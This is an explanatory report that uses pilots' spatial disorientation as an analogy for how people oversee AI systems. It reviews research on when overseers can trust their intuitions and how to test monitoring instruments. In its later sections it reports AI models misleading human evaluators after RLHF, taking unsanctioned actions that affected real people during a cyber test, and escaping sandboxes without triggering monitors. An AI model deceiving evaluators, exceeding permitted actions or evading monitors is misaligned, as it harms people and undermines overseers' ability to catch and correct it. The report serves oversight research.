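# When human overseers should trust instruments over their own intuitions about AI behavior

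## What spatial disorientation is and why it is compared with overseeing AI

Spatial disorientation is a pilot's false sense of the aircraft's attitude, position or motion. Attitude is the aircraft's angle to the horizon, made up of pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and bank (how far the wings tilt to one side). Pilots seldom misjudge attitude on a clear day, when they can see the horizon. In cloud, or over dark water at night, they lose that view and rely on their sense of balance, which works well on the ground but badly in a moving aircraft. They can feel certain they are flying straight and level while the aircraft turns and descends. Flight instructors therefore teach them to fly by the instruments and disregard what they feel.

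People who oversee AI systems seem to face a similar problem. They read what a system writes, form an impression of what it is doing, and sometimes have measurements that conflict with that impression. Whether they should trust the measurements, as a pilot does, depends on how similar the two problems are, which in turn depends on what goes wrong in the cockpit. Some disorientation is visual, as when a pilot mistakes a sloping cloud bank for the horizon. Illusions of balance are more useful for the comparison because physiologists can predict which way the pilot will err and by roughly how much.

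### Rotation that a pilot does not feel

Each inner ear contains three semicircular canals, fluid-filled rings roughly at right angles to one another. When the head turns, the canals turn with it, but the fluid lags behind and presses on a gelatinous flap that closes off each canal. The flap bends the hair cells embedded in it, and their nerve signals produce the feeling of turning. The fluid lags only when the rate of rotation changes (angular acceleration). For ordinary head movements, which start and stop within a second or so, the bending of the flap is a good enough measure of the speed of rotation, because it adds up the acceleration over time.

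The canals do not detect a rotation that starts gently enough. In the laboratory, people do not feel a rotation until the angular acceleration multiplied by its duration exceeds about 2.5 degrees a second (Stott, 2013, *Orientation and disorientation in aviation*). Physiologists call this Mulder's law, and it applies to accelerations that last less than ten seconds. If an aircraft begins to roll to the left and reaches 2 degrees a second within a second, the pilot feels nothing because the roll is below the threshold. If the rate then stays constant, the canals have no acceleration to respond to. After 15 seconds at that rate, the aircraft has rolled 2 × 15 = 30 degrees and is in a distinct left turn.

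The threshold varies with the person and the conditions. Duran's *Spatial Disorientation*, a short US Federal Aviation Administration article for pilots, puts it at about 2 degrees a second. In flight tests, blindfolded pilots could feel rolls of 2 degrees a second but not reliably rolls of 1 degree a second. At that slower rate, the same bank takes half a minute to develop. Those pilots had nothing else to do, and Stott expects the threshold in real flight to be much higher than in the laboratory, particularly when the pilot is distracted.

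The canals also stop detecting turns that the pilot felt at the start. If the turn continues at a steady rate, the fluid catches up with the walls of the canal, the flap springs back, and the feeling of turning has faded after 10 to 20 seconds. When the turn ends, the fluid keeps moving and bends the flap the other way. The pilot then feels a turn in the opposite direction, although the aircraft is flying straight.

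In a balanced turn, a pilot does not feel the tilt as a person on a sloping floor would. The lift of the wings always pushes at right angles to them, so the occupants feel their weight pressing straight down into the seat whether the wings are level or not. This is why a gentle turn feels like level flight to airline passengers who aren't looking out of the window.

### The leans and the graveyard spiral

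Pilots call the most common of these illusions the leans. It usually begins with a roll that is too slow to feel, say to the left. The pilot sees the left bank on the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows the aircraft's angle to an artificial horizon, and briskly rolls back to level. The pilot feels only this second roll, so the aircraft seems banked to the right even though its wings are level. Many pilots lean left in their seats to sit "upright", which gives the illusion its name. Rolling left again would feel correct, but it would restore the original bank. Duran writes that the same illusion can occur when a gust suddenly tips the aircraft and it returns to level too gradually for the pilot to notice.

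The leans can last for many minutes, but Stott considers them seldom dangerous. The pilot has noticed the disagreement, and training takes over. In the graveyard spiral the pilot has not noticed, and each correction makes the situation worse:

1. The aircraft is in a bank, because of an unfelt roll or because a deliberate turn has gone on long enough for the feeling of turning to fade. The pilot feels level.
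2. Part of the lift now points sideways. At 30 degrees of bank only 87% of it (the cosine of 30 degrees) still acts upward, and unless the pilot adds lift the aircraft starts to lose height.
3. The pilot sees the altimeter falling and pulls back on the controls. With the wings level this would stop the descent. In a steep bank it mainly tightens the turn.
4. If the pilot does begin to level the wings, the canals produce the feeling of a turn the other way. It seems like a mistake, so the pilot rolls back into the bank, and the spiral steepens.

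To recover, the pilot has to level the wings before raising the nose, which means holding a control input that feels wrong while the ground approaches. Few people without instrument training manage this, as researchers at the University of Illinois showed in a 1954 experiment.

### Acceleration that feels like a climb

Tilt and straight-line acceleration act on a different part of the inner ear, the otolith organs, which are small beds of hair cells under a layer of chalky crystals. The crystals slide backward when the head tips back, because gravity pulls them, and also when the body accelerates forward, because they lag behind. Kim and Kirollos (2026), in *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft*, trace the confusion between tilt and acceleration to Einstein's equivalence principle, which says that gravity and acceleration have physically the same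 effects.

The size of the error follows from the geometry. A pilot who accelerates forward in level flight feels gravity, *g*, pulling down and an inertial force, *a*, pulling back. The two add up to a single force that points down and to the rear, and without a visible horizon the pilot takes its direction for the vertical. The angle between that direction and the true vertical is the climb that the pilot feels and the aircraft is not making:

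illusory pitch = arctan(*a*/*g*)

An acceleration of 0.2 *g* creates an illusory nose-up pitch of arctan(0.2), or about 11 degrees. The total force grows by only 2%, so the pilot hardly feels any heavier. Even a slow transport can produce the illusion. If it goes from 100 to 130 knots in ten seconds after take-off, it accelerates at about 0.16 *g*, which adds about 9 degrees to the pitch the pilot feels. If the aircraft is actually climbing at 6 degrees and the pilot pushes the nose down by 9, it descends at 3 degrees, the usual slope of a landing approach.

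Stott shows why pushing the nose down makes the pilot feel it rise further. The engines' thrust is unchanged, so the backward pull on the pilot stays about the same, but pushing on the controls reduces the wings' lift and with it the downward part of the force. If lift falls to 0.8 of the aircraft's weight, the angle the pilot feels becomes arctan(0.2/0.8), about 14 degrees, and the pilot may push again. Investigators have recognized the result since the Second World War as the dark night take-off accident, in which an aircraft in working order flies into the ground at a shallow angle some distance beyond the runway.

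A similar reaction preceded the loss of Atlas Air flight 3591, a Boeing 767 cargo flight that was descending towards Houston in 2019. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the aircraft's go-around mode, which adds thrust and raises the nose to break off a landing, was switched on accidentally, probably when turbulence knocked the first officer's wrist against a switch. About six seconds later, as the aircraft sped up and began to pitch towards 4 degrees nose-up, someone, most likely the first officer, pushed the controls forward. The aircraft went into a steep dive and hit the ground 32 seconds after the mode change. When explaining his response, the NTSB considered the false sense of climbing, called the somatogravic illusion. It also found that an effective scan of the instruments would have shown both pilots what had changed.

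### What the pilot knows: three types of disorientation

Specialists in aviation medicine classify disorientation by the pilot's awareness of it. In unrecognized disorientation, or Type I, the pilot suspects nothing and steers by the false sensation. In recognized disorientation, or Type II, the pilot notices that something is wrong, but some pilots mistakenly conclude that the instrument is broken or that the aircraft is not responding to the controls. In incapacitating disorientation, or Type III, pilots usually know that they are disoriented but are unable to act. For instance, reflex eye movements after violent rolling can make the instrument panel impossible to read.

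A single episode can pass through more than one type, and most begin unrecognized. Thirteen pilots interviewed for *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* (Dixon, Clark and Endsley, 2026), with a median of 6,000 flight hours, estimated that an episode typically goes unnoticed for 1 to 15 seconds. At 2 degrees a second, an unfelt roll reaches a 30-degree bank in 15 seconds. Some episodes must go unnoticed for longer, because these pilots could describe only episodes they had noticed and survived.

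Pilots who recognize that they are disoriented do not always recover. One American F-15 pilot, flying in cloud at night, told his flight leader that he was upside down. He left the formation, entered a wide spiral and hit the desert less than a minute later, although the leader told him several times to level out.

Even so, most of the accidents come from disorientation that the pilot never noticed. The usual estimate, which Dixon and colleagues also cite, is 85%. Stott traces it to a survey of British military accidents from 1983 to 2002, in which that share of the pilots in disorientation accidents had still not recognized the problem when the crash became inevitable. Half of the accidents involved distraction. The 85% figure comes from one country's armed forces, and investigators often have to infer what a pilot believed from the weather and the flight path. A separate survey, in which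 military pilots described their own incidents, gives the figure some support. Of the incidents they rated as significant or severe for safety, 75% involved unrecognized disorientation.

### How common it is, and whether experience helps

Estimates of disorientation's share of accidents vary widely. Kim and Kirollos list figures from 4% of the most serious accidents in the French Air Force (2000–2004) to 56.5% of major accidents in the Greek air force (1990–2005). The gap probably reflects differences in how investigators classify accidents as well as in how pilots fly. In American civil aviation, disorientation accounted for 7.4% of fatal accidents between 2003 and 2021. Disorientation accidents are unusually deadly. Dixon and colleagues report that more than 60% of those in two decades of US Air Force data were fatal.

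In the British survey, the rate of disorientation accidents in helicopters stayed at 1.0 per 100,000 flying hours from the first decade to the second, while the rate of helicopter accidents of all kinds fell from 4.1 to 2.4. Disorientation's share of accidents therefore rose from 24% to 42%.

Surveys of working pilots show that trained people have these illusions. Kim and Kirollos compare four air forces, in which 92% of British respondents, 76% of American, 67% of Dutch and 41% of Polish had experienced the leans. In the American survey, the average pilot had experienced 10.6 of the 34 illusions listed. Stott objects to treating such numbers as a measure of danger, because a pilot must notice an illusion to report it, and a pilot who has noticed it is arguably no longer disoriented. In more than 300 incident reports that military pilots wrote in their own words, the term "illusion" appeared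 once. Pilots with in-flight disorientation training reported more episodes than others, presumably because they had learned what to look for. The surveys therefore show that nearly all pilots have these false sensations, but they are much weaker evidence of how often pilots act on them.

In *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues (2020) tested whether misleading motion makes pilots respond wrongly to the attitude indicator. The simulator first tilted 18 airline pilots too slowly for them to feel, while the indicator still showed level flight. Then the indicator went dark, and about half a minute later the simulator rolled the pilots back fast enough to feel. When the indicator came on again, the pilots had to use it to level the wings at once. In the critical runs, it showed a bank opposite to the roll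 they had just felt. The pilots steered the wrong way in 19.4% of runs with misleading motion, compared with 6.9% without it. Seven of the 18 made the error the first time the indicator conflicted with what they had felt, but none did by the fourth.

Long experience made no visible difference. Pilots who averaged about 17,000 flight hours erred in 20.0% of the critical runs, and pilots who averaged 2,300 hours erred in 18.8%. The groups, of ten and eight pilots, are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Kim and Kirollos mention one simulator study in which pilots with more hours detected disorientation better, but others found no clear relation. When the indicator came on and showed level wings, no pilot made an error, so the errors in the critical runs were not simply reactions to the motion. This matters for any advice to "trust the instruments", because the pilots who erred had looked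 at a working instrument and misread it in line with what they already believed.

### Why confidence is no warning

A measurement can be wrong because of noise, which scatters readings on both sides of the truth, or bias, which pushes every reading the same way. Averaging more readings reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose a pilot's sense of pitch had a bias of 11 degrees and a random scatter of 5 degrees. One reading would typically be off by about 12 degrees (the square root of 11² + 5²), and the average of a hundred independent readings would still be off by about 11.

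The sense of balance in cloud is biased in this way, so attending to it more closely makes the pilot more confident in the wrong answer. A second opinion may not help either if it comes from someone in the same aircraft. Stott describes a helicopter that approached a North Sea oil platform at night in 2009 while both pilots looked for the lights of the landing deck. A helicopter feels level to its occupants whatever its pitch, because the rotor pulls in nearly the same direction relative to the cabin. Both men felt that they were high above the platform and about to overshoot it. They hit the sea 300 metres short, with the nose 22 degrees up, and survived.

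Sharper senses would not solve the problem. Stott points out that electronic accelerometers in place of the otolith organs would give the same reading, because the force on the pilot does not contain the information the pilot needs. Birds have the same problem, and pigeons stayed on the ground during the London smogs of the 1950s. The solution is a different kind of measurement, such as that of the classic attitude indicator, which contains a spinning gyroscope that holds its direction while the aircraft moves around it.

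Pilots can't detect the bias from how sure they feel. People are usually right to grow more confident when several senses agree, but in an accelerating aircraft the skin, muscles and inner ear agree because the same misleading force acts on all of them. The NTSB's *Rapid Descent into Terrain, Island Express Helicopters Inc. Sikorsky S-76B, N72EX* describes a January 2020 crash at Calabasas, California, that killed all nine people on board. The pilot had tried to climb out through cloud, and at about 2,370 feet the helicopter began to drop rapidly in a left turn. Two seconds later an air traffic controller asked for the pilot's intentions, and the pilot replied that the flight was climbing to 4,000 feet. Nothing in the reply suggests the pilot knew the helicopter was going down, although the descent had only just begun and the pilot may have been stating a plan rather than a sensation, since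 the controller had asked about intentions.

### The question for AI oversight

In this report, an *overseer* is a person responsible for noticing and stopping unwanted behavior by an AI system, such as an engineer who approves or rejects an AI coding assistant's changes to a shop's website. An *instrument* is any measurement of an AI system whose result does not depend on the overseer's impression, such as an automatic log of every file the assistant opened. An *intuition* is a quick, confident judgment that the person cannot explain step by step. The engineer has one if they read the assistant's clear and courteous explanation and immediately feel that the change is fine.

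Suppose the log shows that the assistant opened the customer database, which the task did not require, but the engineer still feels that nothing is wrong. The case for disregarding that feeling, as a pilot disregards the leans, depends on three facts about people and AI systems that can't be established from aviation. First, overseers would have to err in a consistent direction, for example by reliably mistaking fluent writing for honest work. Scattered mistakes would call for a different remedy, such as more reviewers. Second, overseers would have to feel about as confident when wrong as when right. Third, the instrument would have to be free of the error that affects their impressions.

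Physics and a century of accident reports have settled these points for pilots. The formula for the false climb gives the size and direction of the error before takeoff, but nobody has such a formula for the engineer's errors. The engineer also has options that a pilot in cloud lacks, such as stopping to read the code. AI instruments are also less reliable than an attitude indicator, if only because an AI system may behave differently when it detects that someone is measuring it, which no aircraft does.

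## Test whether your intuition about the AI is reliable

Every pilot's sense of balance is misleading in cloud, but some quick judgments are very good. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in neonatal intensive care units who could pick out babies with a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but researchers who went through past cases with them eventually identified the signs, some of which were missing from the medical literature. An overseer who suddenly distrusts an AI system can't tell from the feeling itself whether it is reliable, like the nurses' judgments, or misleading, like a pilot's sense of balance in cloud.

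### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein on the successes of experts such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree and found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted the psychologist Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition: something in the situation matches something in memory, and memory supplies the answer. If that is right, a quick judgment can be skilled only under two conditions:

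1. The environment is regular. It offers cues that go reliably with whatever the person is judging, even if the person can't name them. The link may be statistical, as in poker, where good players still lose many hands.
2. The person has had enough opportunity to learn those cues. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, which applies the two conditions to coaching, spells this out as enough exposure together with "timely and reliable feedback".

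Experts who forecast political events many years ahead don't meet the first condition, and their forecasts are no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Even firefighters who have saved many houses don't meet the second condition when they face a skyscraper with unfamiliar structural damage.

Feedback can also be misleading even when it is prompt and plentiful. Kahneman and Klein give an example of what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a "wicked" environment. In the early twentieth century, a hospital physician often suspected that particular patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected the ones he suspected, and his predictions kept coming true.

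Confidence does not show whether the conditions hold, because it depends largely on how well the available information fits together and much less on its quality. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, but his feeling of knowing each candidate remained as strong as before.

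Expertise also varies between tasks within the same job. An auditor may be skilled with accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. An overseer therefore has to apply the two conditions to each kind of judgment separately.

### Honesty, competence and the next action

For an engineer who oversees a coding assistant on a shop's website, the two conditions are easiest to meet when predicting what the assistant will do next. Over a few weeks the engineer sees thousands of steps and learns within seconds whether each prediction was right. If the assistant has always run the tests after editing a file, the engineer will notice when it skips them. But nearly all of these steps are harmless, so the engineer learns to spot unusual steps and learns much less about which of them are dangerous.

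Competence is harder to judge because the feedback is uneven. A test shows within minutes whether a checkout page loads, while a security hole may go unnoticed for a year. Engineers also learn only from the work they check. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents submit for approval before starting work. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result.

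Intuition is least reliable for judging whether the AI is honest. When the assistant misreports what it did and the engineer believes it, nothing corrects the engineer, who remembers the report as honest. The engineer learns only from the deceptions that fail. The environment may even be wicked in Hogarth's sense, because developers train models partly on people's approval. If people approve of whatever sounds candid, training produces models that sound candid whether or not they are honest, and the overseer's intuition about honesty becomes less reliable.

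All three judgments become less reliable when the model changes. Infants show the same signs of infection today as they did ten years ago, so a nurse's experience accumulates. But AI developers release new models every few months, and an overseer who has learned how one behaves can't assume that the next will behave the same way.

### Predicting what a model can do

People judge a model's competence partly by generalizing from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of this, using questions from 79 kinds of test. In each example, a participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then revised the estimate or kept it.

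For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how the AI did on one did not change people's confidence that it could answer the other. When people did change their minds, they seemed to reason much as they would about a person, for whom success at one task implies success at an easier one in the same field. This reasoning often fails for language models. Meta's Llama-2 correctly calculated the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

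Such errors matter because they affect which work people hand over. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second, more capable model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable kind. If a user correctly judges the first model and gives it only arithmetic, but trusts the second with equal amounts of all three subjects, the more capable model will get a third of its work wrong while the first gets everything right.

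Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. GPT-4, the most capable, scored highest (0.569) if users relied on a model whenever they thought it was more likely to be right than wrong. If users demanded 99% confidence, so that wrong answers weighed 99 times as much as right ones, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored 0.392. That gap is small, and the researchers estimated people's expectations with a program trained on the survey instead of asking people about every question. The models are long out of date. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a separate test from the same period, by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than random guessing.

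### Feeling faster while working more slowly

A trial with professional programmers shows how far impressions can differ from measurements. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task.

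The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI allowed. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The same developers were fairly good at forecasting how long individual tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without (1 is a perfect correlation, 0 is none). Kahneman and Klein's second condition can explain why they judged this better than the AI's effect on their speed. Developers finish hundreds of tasks and learn how long each one took, but they almost never do the same task both with and without AI, so they get no feedback on what the AI contributed. Some also found the work less effortful with AI, which people may mistake for working faster.

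The trial was small, and the uncertainty range for the slowdown is 2% to 39%. The developers logged their own hours, although the researchers could check many of the logs against screen recordings. The developers knew their projects unusually well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to AI-assisted programming in general.

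It would be a mistake to apply the first trial's result to the tools of 2026. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI had changed the original group's completion times by −18% (range −38% to +9%) and the new group's by −4% (range −15% to +9%). These figures suggest that AI saved time, but METR considers them unreliable because the developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks with the most to gain. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than in early 2025, but can't say by how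 much.

With the experiment compromised, self-reports are easier to obtain than measurements. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported a median increase of 3 times in their speed and 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question. Seven people reported gains of 10 times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial and lowered their estimates. They may also have overcorrected, or they may do different work.

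Many of these workers are probably right that AI makes them faster. But the developers in the first trial also felt faster when they were actually slower, so the feeling is poor evidence either way. People's sense of the quality of their work may be just as unreliable. Felder and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote code with an AI assistant produced more security flaws and rated their code as more secure.

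### Models that learn what convinces people

The developers in METR's trial misjudged their own work. Overseers also have to judge text that training may have shaped to win their approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers and a second program learns to imitate their ratings. Training rewards the model for answers this program rates highly.

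*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

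Evaluators' judgments got worse mostly because of misses, which are bad cases that a person or an instrument fails to flag. Here, a miss is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts. On the passages, the share of wrong answers that evaluators missed rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In one version of the passage task, evaluators ended up wrong in 58.5% of all their judgments. Tossing a coin would have made them wrong half the time, so something was probably biasing them towards the wrong verdict.

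Carelessness does not explain the evaluators' mistakes either, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The programs had become harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators thought of. On the passages, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less, and evaluators endorsed more of its wrong answers with complete confidence.

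The models had 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. For the programs, the researchers also replaced human ratings with a reward for passing the two easiest tests. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. The problem therefore arises when a developer rewards what looks right to a hurried reader, and an overseer seldom knows how much of a model's training worked this way.

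### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, while working towards an answer. It reads like someone thinking aloud, and overseers may feel they are following the model's thinking.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning text influence the next step. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the next step. If the step's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as influential. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each, trying to pick the one influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither education nor experience with AI made a difference.

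One question was about a runner who does 3 sprints of 60 meters, 3 times a week. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters" after an earlier sentence, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", but wrote something else without that sentence. The earlier sentence looks like filler, and readers might reasonably assume that a sentence restating the problem had made the difference.

Agreement among readers helped only a little. When at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, they were right about 40% of the time. Like the two helicopter pilots over the North Sea, these readers probably shared a source of error, in their case reading habits learned from text written by people.

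The test is severe. If a trace states a fact twice, deleting either sentence may change nothing, even though the model relies on the fact. An overseer looking for a stated plan to delete a database also doesn't need to know which sentence caused which. The result is mainly evidence against the stronger claim that a reader can reconstruct from the trace why the model did what it did.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether seeing the trace helps people catch wrong answers in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for people who also saw the full trace and 60.4% for people who saw arguments for and against the answer. Readers of the trace did better mainly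 because they accepted more of the right answers (76%, compared with 61% for those who saw only the answer). They accepted about as many of the wrong ones (55% against 53%). Readers of the two-sided arguments accepted 68% of the right answers and only 47% of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures support a more favorable view, since the extra acceptance went almost entirely to correct answers. But with 25 people in each group and eight judgments per person, chance could account for differences of this size. The trace did not reduce misses, while the arguments against the answer apparently did, which matters to an overseer whose job is to catch errors.

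People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) also said that long traces overloaded them and that they turned to outside checks, such as searching the web for a claim. Participants in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found summaries easier to understand than the original traces. But ease of reading is a poor reason to prefer summaries. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read a summary judged 56.2% of answers correctly, a smaller share than people who read the whole trace.

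### Readers who could tell

Some people have excellent intuitions about language models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to sort articles written by humans from articles written by AI. Four participants who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Five who often used the models for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged 4%, with no training and no feedback during the experiment. By majority vote, those five misjudged 1 article out of 300, and only one of the automatic detectors tested did about as well.

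Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions were probably met. AI-written articles had strong regularities at the time, including frequent use of words such as "testament" and of the names Emily and Sarah. People with one of those names appeared in 63% of one model's articles. And someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day gets constant practice at recognizing AI writing, because they read a lot of text and always know where it came from.

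The two groups differed much less in confidence than in accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 4.03 for the group that scored near chance and 4.39 for the skilled readers.

The experiment also shows that a person's skill at spotting AI writing can fail when the model changes. One of the five, Annotator 3, caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three rounds. The researchers then switched to o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new to all five, and Annotator 3 caught 17%. When they instructed the model to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, Annotator 3 caught none. Annotator 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and the new model used both. The other four still did well, and the group vote stayed almost perfect because the five relied on different clues. Several overseers are therefore more reliable than one if they notice different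 things.

None of this shows that frequent users can sense dishonesty. They practiced on text whose source they knew, but people who chat with a model all day seldom learn which of its statements about its own work were false.

### Keeping score

Overseers can find out which of their intuitions resemble those of the skilled readers by recording predictions and scoring them:

1. Choose a question that something other than your impression will settle, for example "Is the assistant's report of this job accurate?", where a second engineer will compare the report with the log.
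2. Write down a probability before seeing the log, the test results or anyone else's opinion. People who know the outcome tend to remember having expected it.
3. Record the outcome, including when it is dull.
4. Keep separate tallies for honesty, competence and next actions, and for each version of the model.
5. After several dozen predictions, calculate the score.

A common choice is the Brier score, which Pacchiardi and colleagues use to grade programs that predict whether a language model will succeed at a task. It is the average squared distance between prediction and outcome:

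Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *n* is the number of predictions, *p* is the probability the overseer wrote down, and *o* is 1 if the predicted event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Because the errors are squared, an overseer who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by writing down 70%, rather than a number that overstates or understates their confidence.

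Suppose an overseer reads 50 reports and gives each a 90% probability of being accurate. Thirty are accurate. Each of those adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 20 inaccurate ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.3 + 16.2 = 16.5, and dividing by 50 gives a score of 0.33. Someone who wrote 50% every time, without reading anything, would score 0.25. The table compares other ways of handling the same 50 reports.

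| What the overseer writes | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 90% for every report | 0.33 |
| 50% for every report | 0.25 |
| 60% for every report | 0.24 |
| 90% for 30 reports, of which 27 are accurate, and 15% for 20 reports, of which 3 are accurate | 0.11 |

An overseer who learns to write 60% is no longer overconfident but still can't tell a good report from a bad one. An overseer's intuition about a particular case is worth consulting only if they can tell the two apart, as the overseer in the last row can.

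Fifty predictions are enough to expose serious overconfidence. Someone who is right 90% of the time would average 45 correct and would almost never get as few as 30. But fifty predictions are too few to distinguish between similar accuracy rates. If someone's true rate is 60%, the number correct will usually vary by chance between 23 and 37.

The base rate is how common bad cases are before anyone has looked at a particular one. When it is low, an overseer can score very well without any skill. If only 2 reports in 100 are inaccurate, an overseer who writes 98% every time scores about 0.02, so the fair comparison is with 0.02, not 0.25. A run of 50 such reports would also contain only about one bad case, too few to learn from, so a colleague has to slip in some reports that are known to be false.

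Sometimes nobody can establish the truth, such as whether a model gave its real reason for a decision. The overseer then can't track how often their intuitions are right and has never had the feedback needed to develop good judgment, so even a strong intuition deserves little trust.

Overseers should restart the tally whenever the developer replaces the model. Annotator 3's record would have been excellent until o1-pro arrived, and a fresh tally would have shown the collapse within about ten AI-written articles.

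## Test whether the instrument is reliable

Engineers test an attitude indicator long before a pilot has to rely on it, but overseers of AI systems often use instruments that are only months old. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. An overseer therefore has to test an instrument as they would their own intuition, on cases where someone already knows the answer.

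### What each instrument reads

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents. The table lists the main instruments for these jobs, with the shop's coding assistant as the example.

| Instrument | What it reads | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral test | What the model does in a situation that someone has set up | Put a fake customer database within reach and count how often the assistant opens it | The model may recognize the test |
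| Monitor of actions | Commands, file changes and messages | Flag every run that opens customer data | A harmful action can look ordinary |
| Monitor of reasoning traces | The text the model writes while working | Flag every trace that mentions getting around a restriction | The model may not write down what matters |
| Probe | Activations, the numbers a model computes internally | Flag runs whose activations resemble those from known false reports | The probe may have picked up an irrelevant pattern |

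A behavioral test with few runs gives only a rough estimate of how often a model misbehaves. In a cybersecurity exercise, UK AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Rare behavior is even harder to measure. If a model does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, a test of 43 runs has a 96% chance of missing it.

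A behavioral test's miss rate is hard to estimate because the testers would have to know what the model does when it has no reason to suspect a test, and if they knew that, they would have little need for the test.

Monitors of actions are easier to score. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and reasoning. To test how well a monitor does with actions alone, the institute told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the results for the weakest sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, code-named DERWENT.

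The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so it amounts to about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). It also isn't quite a miss rate, because some of the other attempts may have failed for reasons unrelated to the monitor. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Even so, the change between models is large, and an overseer who had measured this monitor on an earlier model would have badly misjudged how well it worked on Mythos 5.2.

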